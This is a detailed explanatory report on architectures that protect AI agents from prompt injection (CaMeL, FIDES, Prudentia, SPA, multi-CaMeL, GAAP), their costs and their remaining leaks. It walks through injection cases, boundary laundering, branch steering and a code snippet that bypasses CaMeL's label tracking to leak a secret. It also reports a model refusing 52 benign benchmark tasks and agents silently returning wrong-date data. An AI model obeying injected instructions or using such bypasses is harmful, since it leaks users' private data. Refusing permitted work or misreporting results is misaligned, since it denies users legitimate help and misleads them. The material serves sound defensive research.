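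A fixed plan can allow more harmful actions than its author expects. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent commits to finding and moving some files. An injection can't add a command to the plan, but it can make the agent find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere little with most of an email assistant's tasks, because the choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a stranger wrote. The plan still has to be flexible, since a request like "Tell my regular collaborators that I am away next week" requires an unknown number of messages to people the planner can't name in advance. A program can handle this with a loop, which is one reason to have the planner write code.

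### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, its planner writes in a restricted version of the programming language Python, because current models already know Python well. The planner works from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, without any emails. For the Project X request, it might write:

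```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_llm("Summarise progress", emails)
manager = look_up_manager_in_directory()
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined LLM, whose output can't become a new line of code. The newest email stays in the mailbox because no line of the program sends it.

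So far, this gives the same protection as a dual-LLM design with variable names. But suppose the employee had said her manager's address was in one of the project emails. The planner would have to use the quarantined LLM to find it, and the stranger could make that model return an outside address. A plain dual-LLM design would then send the summary to the stranger while following its plan exactly. The DeepMind team found this flaw in Willison's 2023 proposal.

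CaMeL fixes this with tags called capabilities. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value made from other values depends on their tags too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. A simple policy for email requires the recipient to come from a trusted source. An address from the company directory passes, but if the address came from the emails, the interpreter stops and can ask the employee to approve it. A policy can also use the reader tags to keep private data from going to people who aren't allowed to read it.

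According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The design could also keep an employee's emails private from the planner's supplier. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined LLM could be a small model on her own computer.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, which the DeepMind team lists as a limitation. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that the guarantee depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. It recommends a smaller language built for security.

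The planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, because it can't look at the results and then adjust its code. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they had to add these formats to the tool descriptions.

The program may contain branches. If the planner writes code that copies in the finance director whenever an email reports a delay, the stranger can fake a delay and trigger the extra copy. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The stranger can choose between branches that the planner wrote but can't add a new one.

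### FIDES and its labels

CaMeL's planner can't read a result and then change its plan. Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop and labels all data for trust and secrecy. Its planner can read a result and then change its plan, but it may lose some of its permissions.

The trust label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When a model or program combines data from two sources, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted:

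T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

For secrecy, the simplest labels are L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊔ H = H. A more useful label is the set of people who may read the data. Something made from two documents should go only to people who may read both, so the join of two such sets is their intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Each set of labels forms a lattice, which here means the labels have an order and any two have a join. The order, written ⊑, runs from less to more restricted, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H.

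The Project X emails might have the labels below. E stands for the employee, M for the manager, C for the colleague and S for the stranger. The example assumes that the company trusts verified mail from its own staff, and that only an email's sender and recipients may read it.

| Email | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's progress report | T | {E, M, C} |
| Manager's question | T | {E, M} |
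| Stranger's message | U | {E, S} |

A summary of all three gets the label

(T, {E, M, C}) ⊔ (T, {E, M}) ⊔ (U, {E, S}) = (U, {E}).

It is untrusted, and only the employee may read it.

The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, also has a label. The context starts as trusted and public because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Before adding a tool result, FIDES checks whether the result would make the context's label more restricted. If so, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can read everything else directly, so FIDES hides less than Willison originally proposed.

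### One allowed call and one blocked call

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name two policies that FIDES can enforce:

- Trusted action (P-T): the decision to call the tool must come from a trusted context, and so must every argument that needs to be trusted, such as the recipient.
- Permitted flow (P-F): everyone who receives the data must be allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S* the set of permitted readers, then R ⊆ S*.

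In their scheme, a tool that sends data out has to satisfy at least one of these.

For the Project X request, the planner searches the mailbox and receives the variable #emails. It asks the quarantined LLM to summarise #emails and receives #summary, labelled (U, {E}). It then asks to send the manager a message with #summary as the body.

The planner has not read the emails, so its decision has the label T. The manager's address comes from the company directory, so it also has the label T. Since T ⊔ T = T, the call satisfies P-T and the message goes out. The call would fail P-F, because {M} is not a subset of {E}, but it only has to satisfy one of the two policies. The employee asked for the summary to go to her manager, and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it there. P-T doesn't require the body to be trusted here, so the stranger may still have distorted the summary.

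Now suppose the planner opens #emails, reads the stranger's instruction and obeys it. It requests a message to the stranger containing the newest email, which only the employee and her manager may read. The context now includes untrusted text, so the decision has the label T ⊔ U = U, and the call fails P-T. Intersecting the email's readers with the context's readers gives {E, M} ∩ {E} = {E}. The stranger is not in that set, so the call also fails P-F. The software blocks the message regardless of how persuasive the instruction was.

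### What the planner loses by looking

Once the planner opens #emails, the context keeps the label (U, {E}), and that label affects later calls unrelated to the attack.

| Later call | If the planner hasn't opened #emails | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager | Allowed by P-T | Blocked |
| Send the summary to the employee herself | Allowed by P-T | Allowed by P-F |
| Change a password, under P-T | Allowed | Blocked |
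| Search the mailbox again | Allowed | Allowed, because searching has no restrictions here |

The legitimate message to the manager fails P-T because the context is untrusted, and it fails P-F because the manager isn't allowed to read the stranger's email. The stranger can therefore block the employee's request by writing to her. If the planner had opened only the emails from the colleague and the manager, the context's label would be (T, {E, M}), and the planner could send the summary to the manager.

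The planner can often avoid opening the emails. To book a meeting only if the project is late, it can ask the quarantined LLM whether any email reports a delay, restrict the answer to true or false, and open only that answer. FIDES can add the type of data to the label, ordered by how much information each type can carry:

true/false ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then let an untrusted true/false answer decide whether to book the meeting while refusing untrusted free text. The stranger can still change the answer, but the policy deliberately allows this exception because one bit is too small to carry an injection.

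Prudentia, a later system by Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a document before opening it, which keeps the context trusted. But if the employee vouches for the stranger's email by mistake, the planner will read the hidden instruction in a trusted context, and P-T will no longer stop the planner from following it.

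Other researchers want to relax the labels by counting only the inputs that seem to have influenced a model's output. *APPA* (2026) keeps the labels strict and strengthens the software that monitors execution.

### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This property means that if two copies of the company's data differ only in their secrets, and the agent takes the same actions in both, then everything an outsider can see afterwards must also be the same. A secret therefore can't pass directly into a public place.

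The proof doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. A stronger property called non-interference would cover those choices, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded.

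Labelling data was easier in the benchmark than it would be in a company. Costa and colleagues knew which fields the benchmark's attacks used, and marked those fields as untrusted. A company has to work out which fields an attacker could use, and if it wrongly marks one as trusted, an injection in that field can go straight into the planner's context.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL and FIDES as rigid because they build the dual-LLM split into their architecture. It also points out that the formal guarantee for FIDES applies to one specific agent loop, so a developer who changes the loop would need a new proof.

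### Agents that remember earlier requests

Suppose the employee asks for the Project X summary on Monday, and on Tuesday says, "Send my manager yesterday's summary." On Tuesday, the planner needs a record that the summary exists, but not the summary's text.

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, stores each result with a label and a description. The description gives the result's format, its purpose, what it represents and which request produced it. Monday's planner wrote the explanatory parts of the description before any tool ran, so they contain nothing from the stranger. Tuesday's planner receives only the description. When its plan retrieves the summary, the original label comes with it, so storing the stranger's text overnight doesn't make it trusted.

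SPA calls the planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined LLM, display something, choose between branches, and repeat steps. A checker then follows the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. It also labels decisions, so if an untrusted answer determines whether a step runs, that step counts as untrusted. If the plan fails the check, SPA rejects the request without letting the planner try again, because repeated attempts could let an unsafe plan change bit by bit until the checker accepted it.

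This check could reject the Project X request. SPA combines the labels of everything that goes into a tool call, so a trusted address and an untrusted summary together count as untrusted. If the email tool accepts only trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before reading any email. If the company lets that tool accept untrusted input, the summary can be sent, but the trust check would no longer stop a plan that took the recipient's address from the stranger's email. A separate tool that can send email only to the manager would avoid the problem.

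SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, because an attacker who supplies a tool could put an injection in its description. In this mode, a model first works out from the request alone which tools the task needs. The planner builds its plan with these imagined tools, and SPA later matches them to real ones. If it can't find a match, the request fails.

Girrens and Wang reduced the attack success rate to zero in the AgentDojo tests. In a version they built with several requests in a row, the rate was 0.2%. The label checks also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

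### Several agents working together

Some companies have a lead agent hand parts of a job to specialised agents. For Project X, the lead agent might get the emails from a mail agent and have its quarantined LLM summarise them. The lead agent then pastes the summary into an instruction telling a messaging agent to send it to the manager. The messaging agent treats the lead agent as its user, so its planner reads the stranger's words as part of a trusted request. The planner may then write a program that also sends data to the stranger.

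Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and showed that it can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a team of three GPT-5.2 agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database made the messaging agent also send the summary to an outside email address. They also proved that if such a team has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, then, under mild assumptions, some request will let that data influence a planner.

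Multi-CaMeL splits each handover into a message, which the receiving planner can read, and variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they pass to another agent. The lead agent can write "Send the summary to the manager" in the message, but it has to pass the summary itself as a variable. The attack stops at the handover because the stranger's words never reach the messaging agent's planner.

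Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents without policies on tool calls, so the experiment tested whether attackers could change the agents' plans, but not whether they could substitute a recipient's address within an approved plan.

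### When the request itself may be hostile

CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and multi-CaMeL all trust the user's request. If an employee's request included an instruction taken from a phishing message, as in Anthropic's Claude Code test, the instruction would therefore satisfy P-T in FIDES, and FIDES would let the data out.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that treats both the request and the model as untrusted. For every tool call, GAAP determines which private data would reach which people or companies, and checks this against the permissions the user has given. If those permissions don't cover the transfer, GAAP prompts the user. The employee would confirm once that her manager may have the contents of the project emails, and GAAP would store her answer. When a hostile instruction directs the model to send the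 newest email to the stranger, GAAP pauses and prompts her again, and the attack fails if she reads the question and refuses.

GAAP also logs what it has disclosed. If an airline has received the employee's passport number, GAAP treats anything the airline sends back as possibly containing it. This prevents a booking confirmation from carrying the number to someone else without her permission.

GAAP blocked every data disclosure attack that Stanley and colleagues tried. It depends on accurate descriptions of who can see the data given to each tool. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and check these descriptions in public. GAAP also protects only the secrecy of the data, so an injection could still make the agent delete a file or send the manager a false summary.

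### What each design needs, permits and guarantees

These guarantees hold only if the developer has built the surrounding software correctly and the labels, policies and tool descriptions are accurate.

| Design | What it needs | What it permits | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM with free summaries | A second model without tools | The planner can react to anything in the summary | Nothing, because an injection can pass through the summary |
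| Dual LLM with variable names or checked values | An orchestrator that stores and passes on values | Plans that need only names, categories or yes/no answers | Untrusted text can't give the planner instructions, but it can change values such as an address |
| CaMeL | An interpreter, result formats, and a policy for each tool | Programs with loops and branches, written before any model reads the data | Untrusted text can't add steps, and every tool call follows its policy |
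| FIDES | Trust and secrecy labels, and a policy for each tool | Step-by-step planning; the planner may open hidden data but then loses permissions | Every tool call follows its policy; under P-F, secrets can't go directly to people who may not read them |
| SPA | Labels, limits for each tool, and a plan checker | One complete plan per request, which can reuse earlier results | No tool runs until the whole plan passes; stored data keeps its labels |
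| Multi-CaMeL | CaMeL in every agent, and separate channels for messages and data | A lead agent can give work to other agents | Untrusted text can't add steps to any agent's plan |
| GAAP | Descriptions of who sees each tool's data, and answers from the user | Repeated planning, even after the model has read untrusted text | Private data goes only to parties the user has approved; the agent's actions may still be wrong |

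## What isolation costs in finished tasks, time and approvals

A quarantined design protects the planner by hiding untrusted text from it, but this interferes with requests that need that text to change the plan. The extra model calls take time and money, and somebody has to write the rules that the software enforces.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Suppose the accountant asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her business partner. The planner can choose both steps, fetching the calendar entries and sending them, without reading the entries, because the same plan works however many meetings she has.

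Suppose she says, "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app." The planner can fetch the list, but it can't choose the next step without the list's contents, because one entry might call for an email and another for a payment.

Costa and colleagues call the schedule request data-independent and the to-do request data-dependent. Their definition considers every state *d* that the user's data could be in. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that would complete the task in that state. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

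⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅.

Sending the contents of a variable counts as the same action whatever the variable holds.

Many data-independent tasks still need a model to read the data. If the accountant wants to send her partner a summary of the schedule, the planner can set the steps in advance, but the quarantined LLM has to write the summary. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo on this basis.

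| Simulated application | Tasks | Fixed plan, no model reads the data | Fixed plan, quarantined LLM reads the data | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 20 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Banking | 16 | 19% | 38% | 44% |
| Slack | 21 | 19% | 38% | 43% |

About a fifth of the tasks are data-dependent, but the share varies so much between task groups that the average is of little use to a buyer. An office that mainly searches and summarises its mail resembles the workspace group and should lose few tasks, while a firm that pays bills from incoming invoices is closer to the banking group and should lose more.

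Many of the banking requests require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES's planner loses permission to make payments once it opens the file, so the task fails. FIDES is working correctly when it blocks these payments, because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from one that a criminal has altered.

Users can sometimes remove a task's dependence on untrusted data by being more specific. "Pay the electricity bill" depends on the bill's contents, but "Pay $140 to the electricity company's saved account" doesn't.

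### How many tasks the designs fail to finish

In Google DeepMind's June 2025 results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Some accounts, including *Operationalizing CaMeL* (July 2025), give 67%, which comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper, published in March 2025. The June result replaces that figure. Comparing the old 67% with the newer 84% gives a loss of 17 percentage points instead of seven.

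Other tests have found much larger losses. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), for example, measured CaMeL as a rival to its own defence. The table shows the difference between an ordinary agent and an isolated one.

| System | Benchmark and model | Published | Completed tasks lost, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | June 2025 | 7 | Google DeepMind |
| FIDES, policy checks off | AgentDojo, o1 | 2025 | 6.3 | Costa and colleagues |
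| FIDES, policy checks off | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 2025 | 23.7 | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, policy checks on | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 2025 | 34.3 | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | October 2026 | 21.6 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | AssetOpsBench, average of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 13.4 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
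| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | November 2026 | 23.2 | Li and colleagues |

Costa and colleagues measured the 6.3-point loss with the policy checks off, when some attacks still succeed, so it reflects the effect of working with hidden variables, not of running a secure system. With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, averaged over the four applications, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent, which had no checks.

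Much of the remaining variation comes from the choice of model. GPT-4o mixed up variable names, didn't always use the quarantined LLM when it should have, and sometimes lost permissions by making an unnecessary tool call. The reasoning model o1 did better, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68% with the checks on.

The type of work also matters. In AssetOpsBench, a lead agent and four specialists handle questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written and used the remaining 112. Most failures under CaMeL occurred because the planner wrote its program before seeing any data and couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

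Some of these failures produced wrong answers. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the lead agent's program processed it as if the dates were correct. A refusal would have been safer because the user could have seen that the task wasn't finished.

Multi-CaMeL, which also separates messages from data when one agent hands work to another, scored a further 3.2 points lower on average and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. Differences that small could be due to chance. None of these tests used policies on tool calls, so adding them would probably cause some extra refusals.

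In tests by Li and colleagues, when there was no attack, CaMeL completed 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent and 64.3% for ToolFence. This result needs more caution because researchers may not tune a competing system as carefully as its developers would, and CaMeL depends heavily on good tool descriptions. Without any defence, Qwen3-max also completed far fewer tasks than the agent in Google DeepMind's comparison.

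ToolFence loses less partly because it restricts the agent less. It lets the model read tool results, then uses ordinary software to compare each sensitive value, such as a payee, with what the user authorised. If the agent needs a step that the original permissions don't cover, a separate LLM can approve it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this LLM sometimes grants overly broad permissions.

The 67% figure and the GPT-4o and o1 results are outdated for someone choosing a design now. So are the results in Li and colleagues' November 2026 paper, which used older models despite its recent date. The loss of 13.4 points with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is the best guide in the table, although newer versions of both models are already available.

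AgentDojo may be becoming less useful for measuring the drawbacks of isolation. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran Fable 5 on a multi-agent version of it, the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, though none contained an attack. They suspect that Fable 5 associated the test environment with prompt injection. A company's own tasks would be less likely to trigger these refusals.

### Time and tokens

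Li and colleagues also timed the systems on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max. The undefended agent took 6.31 seconds on average, ToolFence 10.3 and CaMeL 81.7. They attribute CaMeL's delay to repeatedly writing code and running it in a restricted interpreter, which requires several model calls per task.

The slowdown varies by model. On AgentDojo cases that contained attacks, CaMeL averaged 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 105 seconds, compared with 14. CaMeL used more than ten times as many input tokens as the undefended agent with Gemini and about four times as many with Llama, well above the 2.8 times in Google DeepMind's results. This may be because a model that writes faulty programs has to keep retrying.

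An extra 75 seconds hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. But a person who makes 50 requests a day and waits for each answer would lose about an hour.

Developers could shorten the delay. FIDES sends the quarantined LLM one question at a time and runs one tool at a time, and Costa and colleagues suggest combining questions and running tools in parallel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary software instead of a model. It reports that these two changes cut time and tokens by up to half in internal tests, but it gives no details of them, so a buyer shouldn't count on that saving.

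### Counting the approvals

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues argued that comparisons like these are biased against isolation. Many agents ask for human approval before they take consequential actions. GitHub Copilot, for example, can read files freely in a code editor but needs the user's permission for other tool calls. When researchers test an undefended agent, they count a task as completed no matter how many approvals it would have needed, but they usually credit an isolated agent only with the tasks it completes without asking for approval.

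Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that count approvals. For each task, *v* is the number of actions that need a person's approval. An ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action, while an isolated agent needs it only for those the policy doesn't automatically allow.

- Human-approval load is the sum of *v* over the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@*k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

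Suppose the accountant tries five tasks with an ordinary assistant and an isolated one, with these invented results.

| Task | Approvals, ordinary assistant | Approvals, isolated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Show a summary of unread mail | 0 | 0 |
| Send today's schedule to her partner | 1 | 0 |
| File three attachments | 3 | 0 |
| Complete ten to-do items listed in an email | 10 | 1 |
| Find out why a tax return failed and resubmit it | 2 | Not completed |

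The ordinary assistant requires 0 + 1 + 3 + 10 + 2 = 16 approvals, and the isolated assistant requires 1. The share of tasks each one finishes depends on how many approvals she is willing to give per task.

| Approvals allowed per task | Ordinary assistant | Isolated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The usual comparison is between the isolated assistant's 60% completion rate and the ordinary assistant's 100%, a loss of 40 points. If neither assistant can ask for approval, the isolated one is 40 points ahead. If both can ask as often as they like, it is 20 points behind because it can't complete the tax return at all, and those 20 points are the real loss in finished work.

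### What Prudentia saves

Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, to require fewer approvals. Its planner has to explain why it needs to open a variable and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. If any of those actions are consequential, it can ask the user to vouch for the data first. In their example, a harmless email lists ten things to do, and the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

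The planner can open the data without approval if no consequential action will follow. In one test, the user asked for a list of appointments and a password reset link from an email. The agent only had to display the answer, so it read the email and finished without any approvals.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for an older model and a newer one, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | Completion with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
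|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals. When Prudentia could also request approvals, it needed about one for every 11 completed tasks, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four.

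GPT-4o did not plan well enough to benefit. With that model, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approvals. The approval load can be misleading on its own, because an agent that completes fewer tasks has fewer approvals to count. FIDES had a load of only 7.8 with GPT-4o, but it completed only 56.3% of the tasks.

Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The ordinary agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Both are data-independent, so this result is close to the best case for isolation.

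These savings require more tokens. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that, with GPT-4o, an agent with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents per AgentDojo task, depending on the application. FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3. The increase is large in percentage terms, but small compared with wages. If an approval takes ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour, it costs about 8 cents, so avoiding one would pay for Prudentia's extra tokens on a task.

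Isolation compares best on these measures when the alternative is an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. If a company's assistant already sends email without asking, isolation won't save any approvals, and users will notice only the tasks that stop working. Without isolation, though, the company accepts a higher risk of leaks in return for convenience.

The test also relies on the assumption that an action that passes the policy check needs no approval. Kolluri and colleagues assume this only for attacks, because a model can still misread a request or invent a detail. The accountant may therefore reasonably want to confirm every payment, and isolation won't remove those approvals.

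### Costs that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark has a small, fixed set of tools, which researchers can cover with a few general policies (Costa and colleagues used three). A large company may have hundreds of internal services, each with its own rules about who may receive what. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that writing a separate policy for each tool leads to duplicated and inconsistent rules. It recommends keeping shared rules in one place, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" is written and checked only once.

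A policy that is too strict blocks legitimate work, and one that is too loose lets data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests matching the checks to the possible harm. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file to a shared folder might need a quick confirmation, and sending an email would need the full checks and strong approval. This is sensible in principle, but the paper does not test it on CaMeL.

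Labels can also be stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues labeled each email as readable only by its sender and recipients, but they point out that people may have shared it more widely. Even if the accountant's client has already sent the same letter to a bank, the label stops the assistant from quoting it to the bank. Someone then has to correct the label or approve the message.

Someone also has to document the output formats that CaMeL's planner needs in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a small, one-time job, which is fair for a fixed set of tools. But if an outside supplier renames a field in its invoices, a plan that worked before can fail, and a developer has to update the description.

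The most damaging effect of isolation may be that people stop using the protected assistant. Suppose the accountant's isolated assistant can't work through her to-do list, so she connects her mailbox to an ordinary assistant that can. Even if she uses it for only one task in 20, an injection can now reach all the mail that assistant can open, and her mailbox is nearly as exposed as it was before isolation. An organisation can block other assistants on its own accounts, but it should also give staff an approved way to finish the tasks that isolation prevents, such as having the assistant draft messages for a person to send.

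### Estimating the cost for a particular mix of tasks

Published averages can't replace a trial with the organisation's own requests. The steps below estimate *C*, the extra yearly cost in the break-even rule, for an imaginary office that makes 1,000 requests a month and pays its staff $40 an hour.

1. Collect a few weeks of real requests and count the data-dependent ones. Suppose there are 300 a month.
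2. Check how many of these users could make specific enough to plan in advance. If they could do so for 100, then 200 data-dependent and 800 data-independent requests remain.
3. Run a sample through both assistants, using the model, tools and policies that the office would really use. Check the answers, because a finished task may still be wrong. Suppose the isolated assistant completes 95% of the data-independent tasks and 60% of the others, while the present one completes 97% and 90%. The office would lose 16 + 60 = 76 completed tasks a month.
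4. Price the lost tasks. At five minutes each by hand, they cost about $250 a month.
5. Count the approvals in both trials, including those on tasks that the assistant never finishes. If isolation removes 700 approvals of ten seconds each, it saves about $80.
6. Add the extra model charges. At 5 cents a request, they come to $50.
7. Find out whether people wait for the answers. An extra 75 seconds on every request would cost about $830 a month in idle time, but almost nothing if staff do other work meanwhile.
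8. Add the work of writing and maintaining policies, labels and tool descriptions, with the initial work spread over the system's expected life. One day of a developer's time a month might cost $600.
9. Ask staff what they would do when the assistant can't complete a task. If they would turn to an unprotected tool, include the risk of a leak through that tool in *Q*, the yearly chance of a leak with strict isolation.
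10. Add the costs and subtract the savings. Without idle time, the total is $820 a month, or about $9,800 a year, and most of it is the developer's time. If isolation cut the yearly chance of a leak by five percentage points, it would pay for itself when a leak would cost more than about $200,000. If staff waited for every answer, that threshold would roughly double.

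## Leaks that remain and how to test for them

A quarantined design can still leak data. The quarantined LLM has no tools, but the orchestrator may send its output to an outsider. If the LLM has read private data, a hostile email can make it copy that data into the output.

### A reply that contains private notes

Suppose a stranger emails the accountant to ask about her fees, and she tells her assistant to answer. The planner writes a plan to fetch the email and her notes, have the quarantined LLM draft a reply from both, and send the draft to the stranger. Hidden text in the email instructs the quarantined LLM to copy the notes into the draft. The planner refers to the draft only by its variable name and never reads it, so it sends the notes to the stranger. Every step follows the plan, and the message goes to the person the accountant meant to answer.

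Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in their case study of an email assistant. The draft could also carry a new injection aimed at the recipient's AI assistant.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses the same case with proofs verified by the proof checker Isabelle. A useful assistant has to disclose some data. Arranging a meeting, for example, reveals when the user is free. Dongol therefore compares two agents that have the same plan and the same software checks. In the first, the attacker controls how the model responds to untrusted text, while in the second, the reference agent, the model never obeys such text. The first agent is "relatively secure" if any two secrets that an attacker can tell apart by injection could also be told apart by sending some email to the reference agent.

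For example, an injection that makes an assistant send its user's calendar adds no leak if the assistant would have sent the same calendar in response to an ordinary meeting request. The injection adds a leak if it also extracts a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

The plain dual-LLM design fails this test because the attacked agent's reply can quote the notes, while the reference agent's reply depends only on the stranger's email. With tags like CaMeL's, the draft counts as private because the model read the notes before writing it, so the interpreter blocks it. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure for the same plan, whatever the quarantined LLM writes. But the interpreter also blocks the honest reply, because the model read the notes before writing that too.

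The simplest remedy is to withhold the notes, since a reply about fees doesn't need them. If a reply does need private data, the developer can give the quarantined LLM only that client's records and require the accountant to approve the exact message. Approving the sending tool in general is weaker than approving each message. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but an injected call runs first under that approval and sends private data instead.

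FIDES can have the same leak because its trusted-action policy doesn't limit what a message reveals. A company should therefore also require messages to outsiders to pass the permitted-flow policy.

### Leaks through the choice of action

A stranger can also learn a secret from which message the assistant sends. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan queries the quarantined LLM, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are written into the program, so they count as public and pass the tag check. A hostile email can make the model answer 1 only if the accountant's notes mention, for example, a tax investigation. The stranger then learns whether they do, and can use the next email to find out something else.

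Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode, in which tags follow data but not decisions. CaMeL also has a strict mode, designed to close this gap by adding a condition's tags to the values it controls. The digit would then count as private because a private answer determined it, and the interpreter would refuse to send it. Dongol's proofs don't cover strict mode, which would also interfere with harmless requests, such as sending a client a reminder only if the accountant's notes show an unpaid bill.

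Tracking conditions correctly is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a way around it in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter refuses to run a program that emails an outsider directly when a bank balance is above some threshold. It allows a longer version, which works roughly like this:

```
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: flag = False
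if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `flag` to False and the interpreter labels it secret. The program then skips the change to `rich`, which stays True and keeps its public label, so the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold because the interpreter labels only the variables that a branch changes, not those a skipped branch would have changed.

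Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop around the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, and this outer loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so a retry can reveal one bit of it. Most information-flow systems tolerate a one-bit leak, but a program that can retry freely can leak a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this risk, but it gives no formal guarantee.

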